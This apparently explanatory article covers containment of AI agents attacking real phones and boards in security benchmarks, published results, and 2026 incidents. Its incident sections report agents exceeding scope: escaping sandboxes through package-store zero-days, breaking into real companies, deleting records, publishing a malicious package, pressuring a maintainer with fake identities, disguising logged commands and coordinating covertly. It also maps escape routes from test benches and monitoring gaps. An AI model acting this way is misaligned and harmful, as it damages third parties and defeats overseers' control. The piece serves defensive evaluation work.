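# Containing AI agents that attack real phones and development boards in security tests

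## What a physical test bench contains and what has to be contained

AI developers test how well their models can attack computer systems so that they can decide which safeguards the models need. In such a test, the model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results in a loop until it reaches its goal or uses up its budget. In most tests, the agent attacks software on ordinary servers. In some, it attacks a physical target device, such as a phone, a router or a development board (a bare circuit board on which engineers try out a new chip). An agent that passes has got past real defences, and the testers need to be sure that it got past only those of the target device.

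*FrontierCyber* is a benchmark of this kind from Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations for AI developers. Its targets include phones, routers, databases and web services. Irregular sets the system under attack, the goal, and the agent's starting position, which covers its tools, credentials and budget. It does not tell the agent where to look or how to attack. In one phone task, the agent starts with access to the browser and must obtain the contact list. In another, the attack starts from an incoming text message and must achieve persistence, which means making a change that survives a restart or a reset. To reach its goal, the agent needs an exploit, which is input or code that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Since Irregular plants no flaws, the exploit may well use a zero-day, a flaw that the product's maker does not know about when the agent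 finds it.

### The parts

The model runs on its developer's servers and has no direct connection to the phone. It produces text, including commands that another machine executes. That machine is the agent's own environment, usually a container or a virtual machine with compilers, disassemblers and similar tools. The agent can study a copy of an app there.

The test bench behind that environment consists of one target device and its control computer, power switch, cables and network. The control computer is wired to the target device, sends it commands and restores it between runs. Commands to an Android phone go through Android Debug Bridge (ADB), the standard tool for controlling the phone from a computer. A router or development board more often receives them over a serial cable. A half-working exploit tends to crash its target, and a crashed board can't respond to commands, so the bench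 needs a power switch to restart it.

A cheaper layout saves a machine by running the agent's commands on the control computer. However, this gives the agent access from the start of the run to the computer that restores the device and reports its condition.

A phone also has radios, typically for the mobile network, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the short-range link used for payments. Each can carry data without using any cable on the bench. The last part of the bench is the network the testers provide, which may contain only the target device or imitate an office full of machines. Irregular runs its physical targets in racks, with repeatable resets and controlled network exposure, so a laboratory may have many such benches side by side.

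### Why testers use hardware

A virtual device, a software imitation of a phone or board that runs on an ordinary server, would make most of this equipment unnecessary. Irregular argues for using real devices because a phone's apps, permissions, radios and system services interact in ways that their designers never fully worked out, and real break-ins happen in those interactions. Irregular builds such tests for a living, but chip design also supports its argument, since some of the defences that an attacker must now beat are in the processor. Two of these, memory tagging and CHERI, address memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. Such bugs once made up about 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, according to Google data cited in Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026).

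Arm published the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. As Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains, each block of memory that a program receives gets a secret tag, and the processor allows access only to requests with the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a write that runs past the end of one block into the next fails. A block gets a new tag when the system reuses it, so an old pointer to it fails too. Google's guide for app makers, Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)*, describes two modes. In synchronous mode the processor stops the program at the offending instruction, while in asynchronous mode the program continues until it next enters the kernel, the core of the operating system. Apple rejected asynchronous mode because the delay gives an attacker time to act. Even synchronous mode misses an overflow that stays inside a single block.

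Google lists the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 families as supporting the feature, though it is off by default for apps. Apple has it always on, for the kernel and other exposed parts of the system, in all iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air; Apple's *Operating system integrity* extends this to devices with A19 and M5 processors or later. Among Qualcomm's chips only the newest flagship offers it, at an estimated price of up to 300 euros, according to Digitec's *GrapheneOS is set to come to more Motorola smartphones*, which keeps it out of cheaper phones. Motorola's Signature 27 uses that chip. The phone is on sale, but as Sharma (2026), in *GrapheneOS says Motorola jumped the gun with the Signature 27 launch*, reported, it needs further firmware and software updates before it can run GrapheneOS, a hardened version of Android that turns tagging on across the system. (Firmware is the low-level software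 stored on a device and its chips.)

The Pixel 11 shows why testers shouldn't rely on a phone's model name to judge its defences. Its chip supports tagging, but in early September 2026 the operating system had the feature switched off, and the firmware passed along an instruction to ignore it. By 12 November, according to Clubic's *Le Pixel 11 aura bien le droit à GrapheneOS*, an interim Android update had made tagging available, and the GrapheneOS developers had confirmed that it worked with their system. Two Pixel 11s running different software can therefore have quite different defences. Testers have to record the software version and check the state of tagging before each run, which on Android takes one ADB query.

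CHERI is a processor design in which the hardware limits what each pointer can reach. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number, and a program can turn almost any number into one. A CHERI pointer also holds the bounds of the object it refers to and a set of permissions, and a one-bit mark distinguishes a valid pointer from plain data. Under the rules in *About CHERI* (Moore, 2025), a valid pointer can come only from another valid pointer, it cannot reach the wrong object, and no operation can widen its privileges. These rules do not depend on a secret, whereas memory tagging works as a defence only while the attacker does not know the right tag.

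CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Products* lists boards, chips and processor designs, but no phones. Arm's Morello board is the most powerful of the older prototypes. According to CHERI Alliance's *Morello*, a limited number are available on loan to organisations that explain why an emulator would not be enough, so testers may be unable to replace a board that an agent ruins. Sonata, a board from the company lowRISC that simulates a small CHERI processor on a reconfigurable chip, is easier to obtain. ICENI, from the British company SCI Semiconductor, is the first silicon version of that small design. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), a post by one of SCI Semiconductor's founders, presented the first batch in March. By September the company had orders worth over £2 million, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026).

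Emulators exist for CHERI too, and the guide to CheriBSD, an operating system for CHERI machines, recommends one to most beginners. Such an emulator applies the design's rules but leaves out the chip's physical quirks, which attackers also use. Apple cites published research that bypassed memory tagging on Pixel phones through speculative execution, in which a processor works ahead by guessing what the program will need. A test on an emulator without speculative execution cannot show whether an agent would find that kind of attack.

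### Ways out of the scope

Testers limit an agent by instruction and by equipment. The prompt normally states the scope, which is the list of systems the agent is allowed to touch, but testers sometimes leave it out. The prompts described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an account of tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, set no limits on where to look. Testers use equipment to restrict egress, which is traffic leaving the test bench for any other network. The strictest restriction is an allowlist, which blocks every destination except those named. An allowlist works even if the agent ignores its instructions, but it cannot stop an agent from leaving the scope by taking over the control computer, because that produces no egress.

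An agent has four routes out of the test bench. One begins in its own environment, where it has the most freedom and can run nearly any program. That environment needs at least a connection to the control computer, and often one to a store of software packages. A flaw or careless setting in either connection can let the agent out before it has done anything to the phone.

Another route is the cable to the control computer, which sends commands to the phone and reads back files, logs and screenshots. An agent that controls the phone also controls what the phone sends back, and can use that data to attack any software on the control computer that handles it carelessly. The danger grows with the size of the installation, because a control computer that serves a whole rack has a cable to every other device in it.

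The target device also has its own network and radio links, which a firewall on the wired side does not block. A phone on a bench may be in range of a mobile mast, the office Wi-Fi and phones in the next room. Switching off the phone's radios would cut these links, but some tests depend on them. Some of Irregular's phone tasks begin with a text message, and others begin from the same network or from nearby.

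Accounts are the easiest route to overlook. A phone signed in to an app store, a backup service or a messaging service holds credentials that work on somebody else's servers. The agent may be able to use them through the phone's ordinary traffic, and an allowlist that lets the phone contact its maker for updates may also let that traffic through. An empty test account limits what the agent can read or delete, but it still connects the agent to a service whose owner never agreed to take part in the test.

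A fifth problem is that the agent may leave changes on the device that are still there when the next run begins. In some of Irregular's tasks, making such a change is the goal. If the reset misses it, the next agent may succeed only because of access the previous one left behind. The leftover code may also become active when the network rules are looser than in the run that produced it. Irregular compares models only within one dated version of the benchmark and at the same time, because the difficulty changes as flaws become public and makers patch them. This pushes a laboratory to test models one after another on the same few phones, with little time between runs.

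### Three ways for containment to fail

An agent usually reaches systems it should not in one of three ways, which people often confuse. It can break an isolation barrier, as OpenAI's models did when they used a zero-day to get out of a sealed test environment, an incident the company disclosed in July 2026. It can use a connection that somebody left open by mistake, as the Claude models did in the cases Anthropic reported the same month. Or it can use a connection that the testers opened on purpose, perhaps because the phone needs a mobile link to receive the text message that starts the test, and then go on to systems they never meant to include.

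If a barrier breaks, testers need a stronger one or a second one behind it. To catch connections left open by mistake, someone has to try every path before the run, a check that Anthropic names among the measures that could have prevented its own incidents. Neither remedy helps with a deliberate connection, which is working as intended, so testers have to rely on a narrow allowlist, a clearly stated scope and live monitoring of the traffic.

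Breaking a barrier also demonstrates more skill than going through an open connection, which takes very little. How the agent judged its situation is a separate matter. Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures, but after a longer study, published in September 2026, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and had reasoned with a bias towards believing that the real internet was a simulation.

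### Why the usual safeguards are off

A released model comes with safeguards against misuse, mainly monitoring and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block help with attacks. Security tests usually run without them, a practice that Anthropic calls standard, because a classifier that blocked the agent halfway through an exploit would lower the score and hide what the underlying model can do. The model's safety training can stay in place when these safeguards are removed. The Claude models in the July report still had theirs, although Anthropic sometimes tests versions without it.

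Testing without safeguards removes a layer of protection that works. Anthropic later found that the classifiers of one of its newer models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The company says such testing is safe only if the containment is adequate. Testers can still use a monitor that halts the run when the agent contacts an outside system, since this need not interfere with what the agent does to the target device.

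### One run from start to reset

In a hypothetical run based on one of Irregular's phone tasks, the agent starts with the privileges of an app that has no special permissions and has to obtain a file from the phone's Downloads folder.

The control computer first reflashes the phone, overwriting its firmware and operating system with known copies. It then reads back the software version, confirms that memory tagging is in the intended state, installs the starting app and places a random string, the flag, in the file. The testers may add markers to catch partial success. In browser tasks, for example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name that the browser has no legitimate way to learn. If the name turns up in the model's reasoning, the agent has very probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal. Before the agent starts, an operator tries forbidden connections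 from the agent's environment and from the phone, and checks that they fail.

The agent then looks for system components that have the access it lacks, copies the code of a few promising ones to its own environment and searches it for a flaw. It tries its attacks on the phone through the control computer, which restarts the app or phone when an attack crashes it. A run can last too long for one person to follow every command. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

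The run ends when the agent submits the flag or uses up its budget. An automatic check compares the submitted string with the flag, but a match does not prove that the agent defeated the phone's defences. The control computer put the flag on the phone, so an agent that had broken into that computer could have read the flag there. Someone therefore has to check how the agent got it.

Finally, the control computer saves the logs, disconnects the phone from the network, reflashes it and repeats the opening checks. An agent that took over the phone may still control the software that responds to those checks, and one that took over the control computer may still control the software that runs them.

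## What published evaluations on real phones and routers report

Irregular published the design of FrontierCyber in June 2026, after about six months of work, and has since released assessments of two OpenAI models. In October, Anthropic described an attack on a locked phone. Academic researchers have also given agents real radios and embedded devices to work on. All of these accounts focus mainly on what the agents could do, so readers have to piece together how the tests handled isolation and resets.

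### How FrontierCyber works

Irregular uses "environment" for the system under attack, "objective" for the goal, and "configuration" for the agent's starting position. Small changes to the environment, such as installing a default app or putting the agent on the phone's own network, can create or remove a way in. The objective stays the same for every model.

Irregular also counts constraints on the run as part of the configuration, but its examples concern the agent's starting position, and none lists systems that the agent must leave alone. Two laboratories could therefore follow this design exactly and still give their agents very different scopes.

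The phone challenges differ mainly in how far the agent starts from its goal. The Downloads task is fairly short because the agent already controls an app on the phone. The longest challenges start outside the phone, including one that begins with a text message and ends with access that survives a reboot. In one challenge that allowed only a text message, a model tried to use the message to start the phone's voice assistant. Irregular does not say whether the attempt worked.

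The hidden flag that proves success may be in a file, in a database or in the state of the device, or it may arrive through a callback, which is a connection that the attacked system opens to a waiting listener. Testers cannot fully isolate the target device in a challenge that uses a callback, because the test bench must allow at least one outgoing connection.

Irregular plants markers of partial success and also gives separate credit for steps like finding a promising point of attack or building part of an exploit. When automatic checks cannot settle a run, experts interpret it with help from a scoring agent, which Irregular calibrates against the experts' grades. Because the experts look at the path the tested agent took, they should also notice if it read the flag off the control computer, though Irregular does not discuss that case.

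Irregular predicts how hard each challenge is, because nobody knows in advance which flaw an agent will find. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands, using properties such as how closely experts have already examined the code and how strong its defences are. For a phone, it starts from the nearest piece of software that it can score, such as a browser if the attack begins with a web link. It then estimates the challenge's difficulty by multiplying that score, which is also an estimate, by factors for the entry point, the objective and the device.

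Irregular calls each dated version of the benchmark a snapshot, which fixes the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. A snapshot may contain the latest software or an older version that Irregular has chosen to keep. Keeping a phone to a snapshot means restoring the same software before every run. Irregular does not say whether its resets erase the user's data, rewrite the firmware or replace the phone.

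### Results for two OpenAI models

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of 226 challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The difficulty bands predicted the models' success poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Irregular warns that any single prediction may be wrong, so it interprets results across the whole suite, but here the averages for entire bands are out of order. The rise from 34 to 86 is good evidence that the newer model is better at these tasks, but the bands are much weaker evidence of how well defended a system must be to stop it.

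Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which fits its lack of successes in the Elite band. However, if the percentages are shares of challenges solved, that band contains only about 30 challenges at most, because 34 successes at rates of 14 to 17% require at least about 195 challenges in the other three bands.

Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the same model solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. Irregular does not explain the later rise to 15%, which could be due to new challenges, a better harness (the program that runs the model as an agent), or flaws that had become public in the meantime. It also gives no dates for the runs behind the newer comparison, so readers cannot tell whether the two models were run at the same time, as Irregular itself requires.

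Neither assessment gives a separate figure for devices. The totals combine phones and routers with databases, browsers and other software, so readers can't tell how often a model broke into a phone. Irregular describes one phone finding from each model and no router findings.

GPT-5.6 Sol found a zero-day in several current phone models from one large manufacturer, including phones with the latest security updates. The flaw let a malicious app, once the owner had installed it, read, change or delete other apps' files. GPT-6 Astra found that on an up-to-date phone, an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. The model tried the attack on its own apps' databases before using it on the target message.

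Both flaws look like mistakes in how a phone checks permissions. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra exploited memory corruption in a database system and in a browser's JavaScript engine, but mentions none in either phone finding. It also does not mention memory tagging or CHERI in either assessment. The published phone results therefore do not show an agent getting past the processor defences that are a main reason for testing on hardware. They fit better with Irregular's argument about how a phone's apps and services interact. A flaw that affects several models from one manufacturer may well be in that manufacturer's own software, which a generic virtual device would not contain.

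Readers need to know which defences were switched on to interpret results like the browser finding. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which normally confines a web page's code, and it states that a complete attack would require a further flaw to escape the sandbox. It describes the phones only as up to date.

One software case offers a rare clue about whether an agent had network access. GPT-5.6 Sol had to break out of a restricted runtime. It found its lead in a fix that the developers had merged into the runtime's code repository 55 minutes before the run began, and it obtained the flag about five hours after the merge. To see a fix that recent, the agent needed either a connection to the live repository or a very fresh copy that somebody had supplied. A live connection would be egress, and Irregular does not say whether it allowed one.

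### Anthropic's locked Pixel 9

On 27 October 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which assesses the abilities and risks of the company's most advanced models, published *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that an unreleased Claude model had built working attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Only the Android attack required physical access. Someone with a stolen, locked phone could connect to it over USB and copy photos and other data without unlocking it.

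The model combined weaknesses in open-source parts of Android with weaknesses in Google Play services, which is closed-source. *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* (Kumari) reported that it did this by analysing code, reverse-engineering and running tests on a Pixel 9. Much of that work does not need a phone, but the model could use the Pixel 9 to learn whether the attack worked. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) described the extraction of files from the locked phone as part of controlled security tests.

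Attacks over USB are awkward to test because the control computer normally uses the same connection to command the phone. ADB works only if the phone's owner has turned on USB debugging, and most owners never do. If testers turn it on to manage the phone, the phone is no longer set up like a typical stolen one. If they leave it off, they need another way to check the phone's state and restore it. Kumari's article does not cover how Anthropic dealt with this.

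How much people helped is also unclear. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the work needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but did not specify what a person did at each step. This matters more for a phone than for a browser, which can run on a server and restart without help. Someone or something has to connect a phone, lock it again after each attempt and restart it when it hangs. Clubic's *Claude a réussi à pirater Chrome, Safari et Android* reports that the project took several months and used a platform that ran many agents in parallel. If several agents shared one phone, each would have worked on a device the others had altered.

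Outsiders can confirm some of Anthropic's results. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude with specific fixes, and the Windows and Linux flaws have entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. Anthropic says Google has fixed the Android flaws too, but The Hacker News found no public record of those fixes. The Android result, the only one of the five that depended on a phone in the attacker's hands, is therefore the hardest to check.

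Disclosure rules partly explain why the published evaluations leave out details. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and waits 45 days after the patch before publishing technical details. Irregular leaves out specifics because the flaws it describes may still be present in systems that people use. Neither reason prevents a laboratory from publishing how many phones it used or how it restored them.

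### Agents on radios and embedded devices

*5UGUE* (Hua, Udeshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fuzzes 5G devices over the air, sending them unusual or malformed radio messages and watching for crashes. The agent runs each test on the device, reads the result and adjusts its next attempt. The team tested six language models on five commercial devices and reported a 12.8-fold improvement in total crashes and a 5.2-fold improvement in unique crashes, so many of the extra crashes were repeats. A crash is not itself an exploit, but it may expose a flaw that an attacker can develop into one.

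Such a test works only with the radios on. Its operators also have to restore the device to a known state after a crash. Otherwise, the next crash may be caused by the previous one, which would make the crash count wrong.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) covers vulnerability research on the firmware of embedded devices, where people had a larger part in the work. The agent asked its human partner to run commands, install tools and buy devices on which it could check its findings. Someone had to handle the Bluetooth hardware so that the agent could load a sniffer, a program that records radio traffic, onto a device. An agent that can do this can write firmware, which is also how a control computer restores a target device. Testers who allow it need a restore method that the agent cannot reach.

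In one case from the same research, testing on a physical device exposed a false finding. The agent reported a flaw in a product's Bluetooth encryption because the firmware image contained blank, constant keys. When the human operator had it keep checking, it recognised from the device's behaviour that the finding was wrong. An evaluator with only the firmware image might have scored it as a success.

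The agents in *LoopHIL* (2026) build radio links on a bench with several devices and do not attack anything. They can reach the hardware only through typed tools, which are predefined commands that take inputs of a fixed form. Safety limits are in the code of those tools, so they do not depend on the agent following its prompt. An independent check against the hardware grades every run, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success.

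Testers could not restrict what an attacking agent sends to the target device in this way, because the agent finds flaws by sending unexpected input. They could still require the agent to use such tools to switch the device's power or reflash it. Testers would still not know whether the limits could withstand an agent that tried to break them, because an agent with a radio link to build has little reason to try.

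### What evaluators disclose about containment

Of the evaluators covered here, only Irregular and Anthropic had agents that found a flaw and then exploited it on a phone. The table compares what is public about their test benches. The details for Anthropic come from accounts by Kumari and The Hacker News.

| | FrontierCyber | Locked-phone test |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Phones and routers, models not named | Pixel 9 |
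| Number of devices | Not stated | Not in Kumari's account |
| Resets | "Repeatable"; method not stated | Not in Kumari's account |
| Isolation | "Controlled network exposure"; rules not stated | Not in Kumari's account |
| Human part in the run | Not stated; experts review results afterwards | "Little", with no breakdown by step, according to The Hacker News |

"Controlled network exposure" could mean a strict allowlist that an operator tests before every run, or a firewall that nobody has checked since installing it. The difference matters in Irregular's case. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the company built the evaluations in all four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations. A misconfiguration had left those environments open to the internet. The incidents show that a company can intend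 to control network access and fail, but SC Media describes the evaluations as capture-the-flag exercises, so they do not show that the phone racks had the same fault.

The missing details matter more because a model that can find unknown flaws in current phones and databases may also find them in the software that connects it to the test bench. Irregular's figures come from runs on its chosen targets and don't measure how well the control computer or the network would withstand the same model. A laboratory that wanted to repeat the phone challenges safely would have to design those parts of the bench itself.

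An escape could have happened even if a capability report doesn't mention one. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing transcripts of past evaluations, and Irregular doesn't mention a comparable search of the FrontierCyber runs in either of its assessments.

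## What incident reports show about agents reaching real systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all acknowledged that agents under test had reached real systems outside the test. Incident reports are good evidence of how containment fails, because investigators can reconstruct events from logs, but not of how often it fails, because they cover only the failures that somebody found. The long list of incidents also reflects only a few separate failures, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had cases in environments that Irregular had built.

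### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began inside OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the benchmark involved as ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents also broke into a copy of a related benchmark, CyberGym, that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and they took private CyberGym files from Hugging Face. Anthropic had to correct the benchmark's name in its own account of the case.

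The agents' environments had no direct internet access. The agents could install software packages only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted itself, with an internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in Artifactory to make it send requests for them. OpenAI does not quote the task prompts in the report, and describes the system prompts for such tests only as lightweight and generic.

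OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage, and responders found that something had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and closed the security holes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

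At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

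METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' conduct with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

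METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first written that they were seeking test solutions. The agents could already work out their flags, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. METR's counts are estimates because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

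In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some commands, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR saw were small. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, testers need at least one record from outside the agent's environment, such as a network log from a separate machine.

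Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had described another, smaller incident a day before the Hugging Face disclosure. The company said it had paused a pre-release model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where developers share code.

### One test builder, four developers

In Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises, an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Irregular meant the exercises to run offline, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents were told that they did, but the misconfiguration mentioned earlier had left the internet connection open. Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about it until July.

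Anthropic's four incidents differ in what the agents did once they were outside:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's later account adds that it deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
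- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets after it failed to reach the fictional one. It broke into one company's application and stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

In OpenAI's incident at Irregular, a model broke into a real website through a basic flaw, then obtained and used credentials to operate it. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

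The evidence on Meta and Google is thinner because it comes from statements to journalists. CTV News reported Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the hacked company's internal systems.

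Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies by guessing passwords in one run and using credentials from public repositories in two others, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google did not make this public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it in September. Google argued that it did not need to disclose the case because the model had done no damage and had disconnected once it discovered the mistake. Critics replied that an agent breaking into outside companies was a serious failure of containment, whatever it did next.

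### The AI Security Institute's open connection

AISI, the British government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* describes running seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models, the prompt listed the range networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. It did not specify how the agents could or could not use the internet.

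In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates come from a single exercise, and the runs were not independent because some agents found accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left on GitHub.

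Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and the developers' safeguards off attacked real targets, but he was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network. AISI accepts part of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The virtual machines kept the agents separate from AISI's own systems, but no agent tried to break out of them, so the case provides little evidence of how strong they were.

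### How long detection took

| Case (all 2026) | Activity outside the test | First detection | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8–13 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 19–20 July at OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic, other three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts |
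| Google at Irregular | May | Late July | Irregular, which alerted Google |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Not stated | By 29 July | Irregular, which alerted OpenAI |
| Meta at Irregular | Not stated | Late July, if Irregular's general statement covers it | Irregular says that it notified all relevant laboratories |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI's security monitoring |

Anthropic's January incident came about four months before Google's, though some press reports, including TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, treated Google's case as possibly the earliest.

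AISI detected its incident fastest, but the agents had still been active for up to three days. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and within an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines. The cases at Irregular went unnoticed for weeks or months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted people to look. Neither of the first two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

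Anthropic's review shows how hard such a search can be. On 23 July, the company began reviewing 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and within a day it had found three incidents across six runs. To select the 141,006 runs quickly, it had used AI agents, and they missed a set that also turned out to have internet access. The fourth incident was in that set, so a more careful reading of the original runs would not have found it.

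Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that this search found the same four incidents, now covering seven runs, and nothing else as severe. Claude's review still depended on a model recognising misconduct by other versions of itself. Seven runs out of 481 million also does not measure how often Claude misbehaves when it can reach the internet, because in most of those transcripts it probably could not.

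### Recurring causes

Two of the organisations had opened a path to the internet for a harmless purpose. OpenAI's agents needed software packages and AISI's needed tools. AISI had put nothing between its agents and the internet. OpenAI had sensibly put a service in between, but the service had more access than its users and accepted complicated requests from them, and many agents shared one set of credentials for it. OpenAI has since concluded that blocking an agent's direct internet access is not enough if the agent can reach a shared service that has it.

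In at least three developers' tests, which involved Opus 4.7, Gemini and OpenAI's model, an invented company had the same name as a real company or web domain. This would have been harmless without an internet connection, but the connection was open, so an agent that could not find its target inside the exercise could find a plausible one outside. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was in scope because it had the right name and was reachable.

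The prompts made it easier for agents to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic left the scope open in its prompts and told Claude that it was in a simulation. An agent that believes this has to explain away every sign that it is on the real internet. Mythos 5 dismissed genuine security certificates as fakes because it did not recognise their issuers, and it treated the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that they were staged.

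Many of the agents were also stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in Artifactory were among those 198. Some of AISI's prompts contained an error that led agents to believe there was no legitimate solution. But AISI says agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions, so seemingly impossible tasks can't fully explain the misbehavior.

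Finally, nobody with the power to stop the runs was watching them. AISI relied on general security monitoring, and Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI had an alert in June, and responders connected it to the right evaluation, but OpenAI had no rule that such an alert ends the run.

### Whether agents stop when the target looks real

Three of the models each appeared to pass or fail the most important test of judgement in only a few runs, so Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the incidents, changed the evidence they saw, and observed what they did.

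When Mythos 5 had clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident but carried on in most of the repeats.

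That last result is also relevant to Google's case. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had "acted appropriately" because it stopped in all three instances. That is encouraging, but Gemini stopped after it had entered the companies' systems, and without repeated runs nobody can tell whether it would usually stop.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The drop is evidence of improvement, but the newer models might take such actions more or less often against a real company.

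### Operational failure or misalignment

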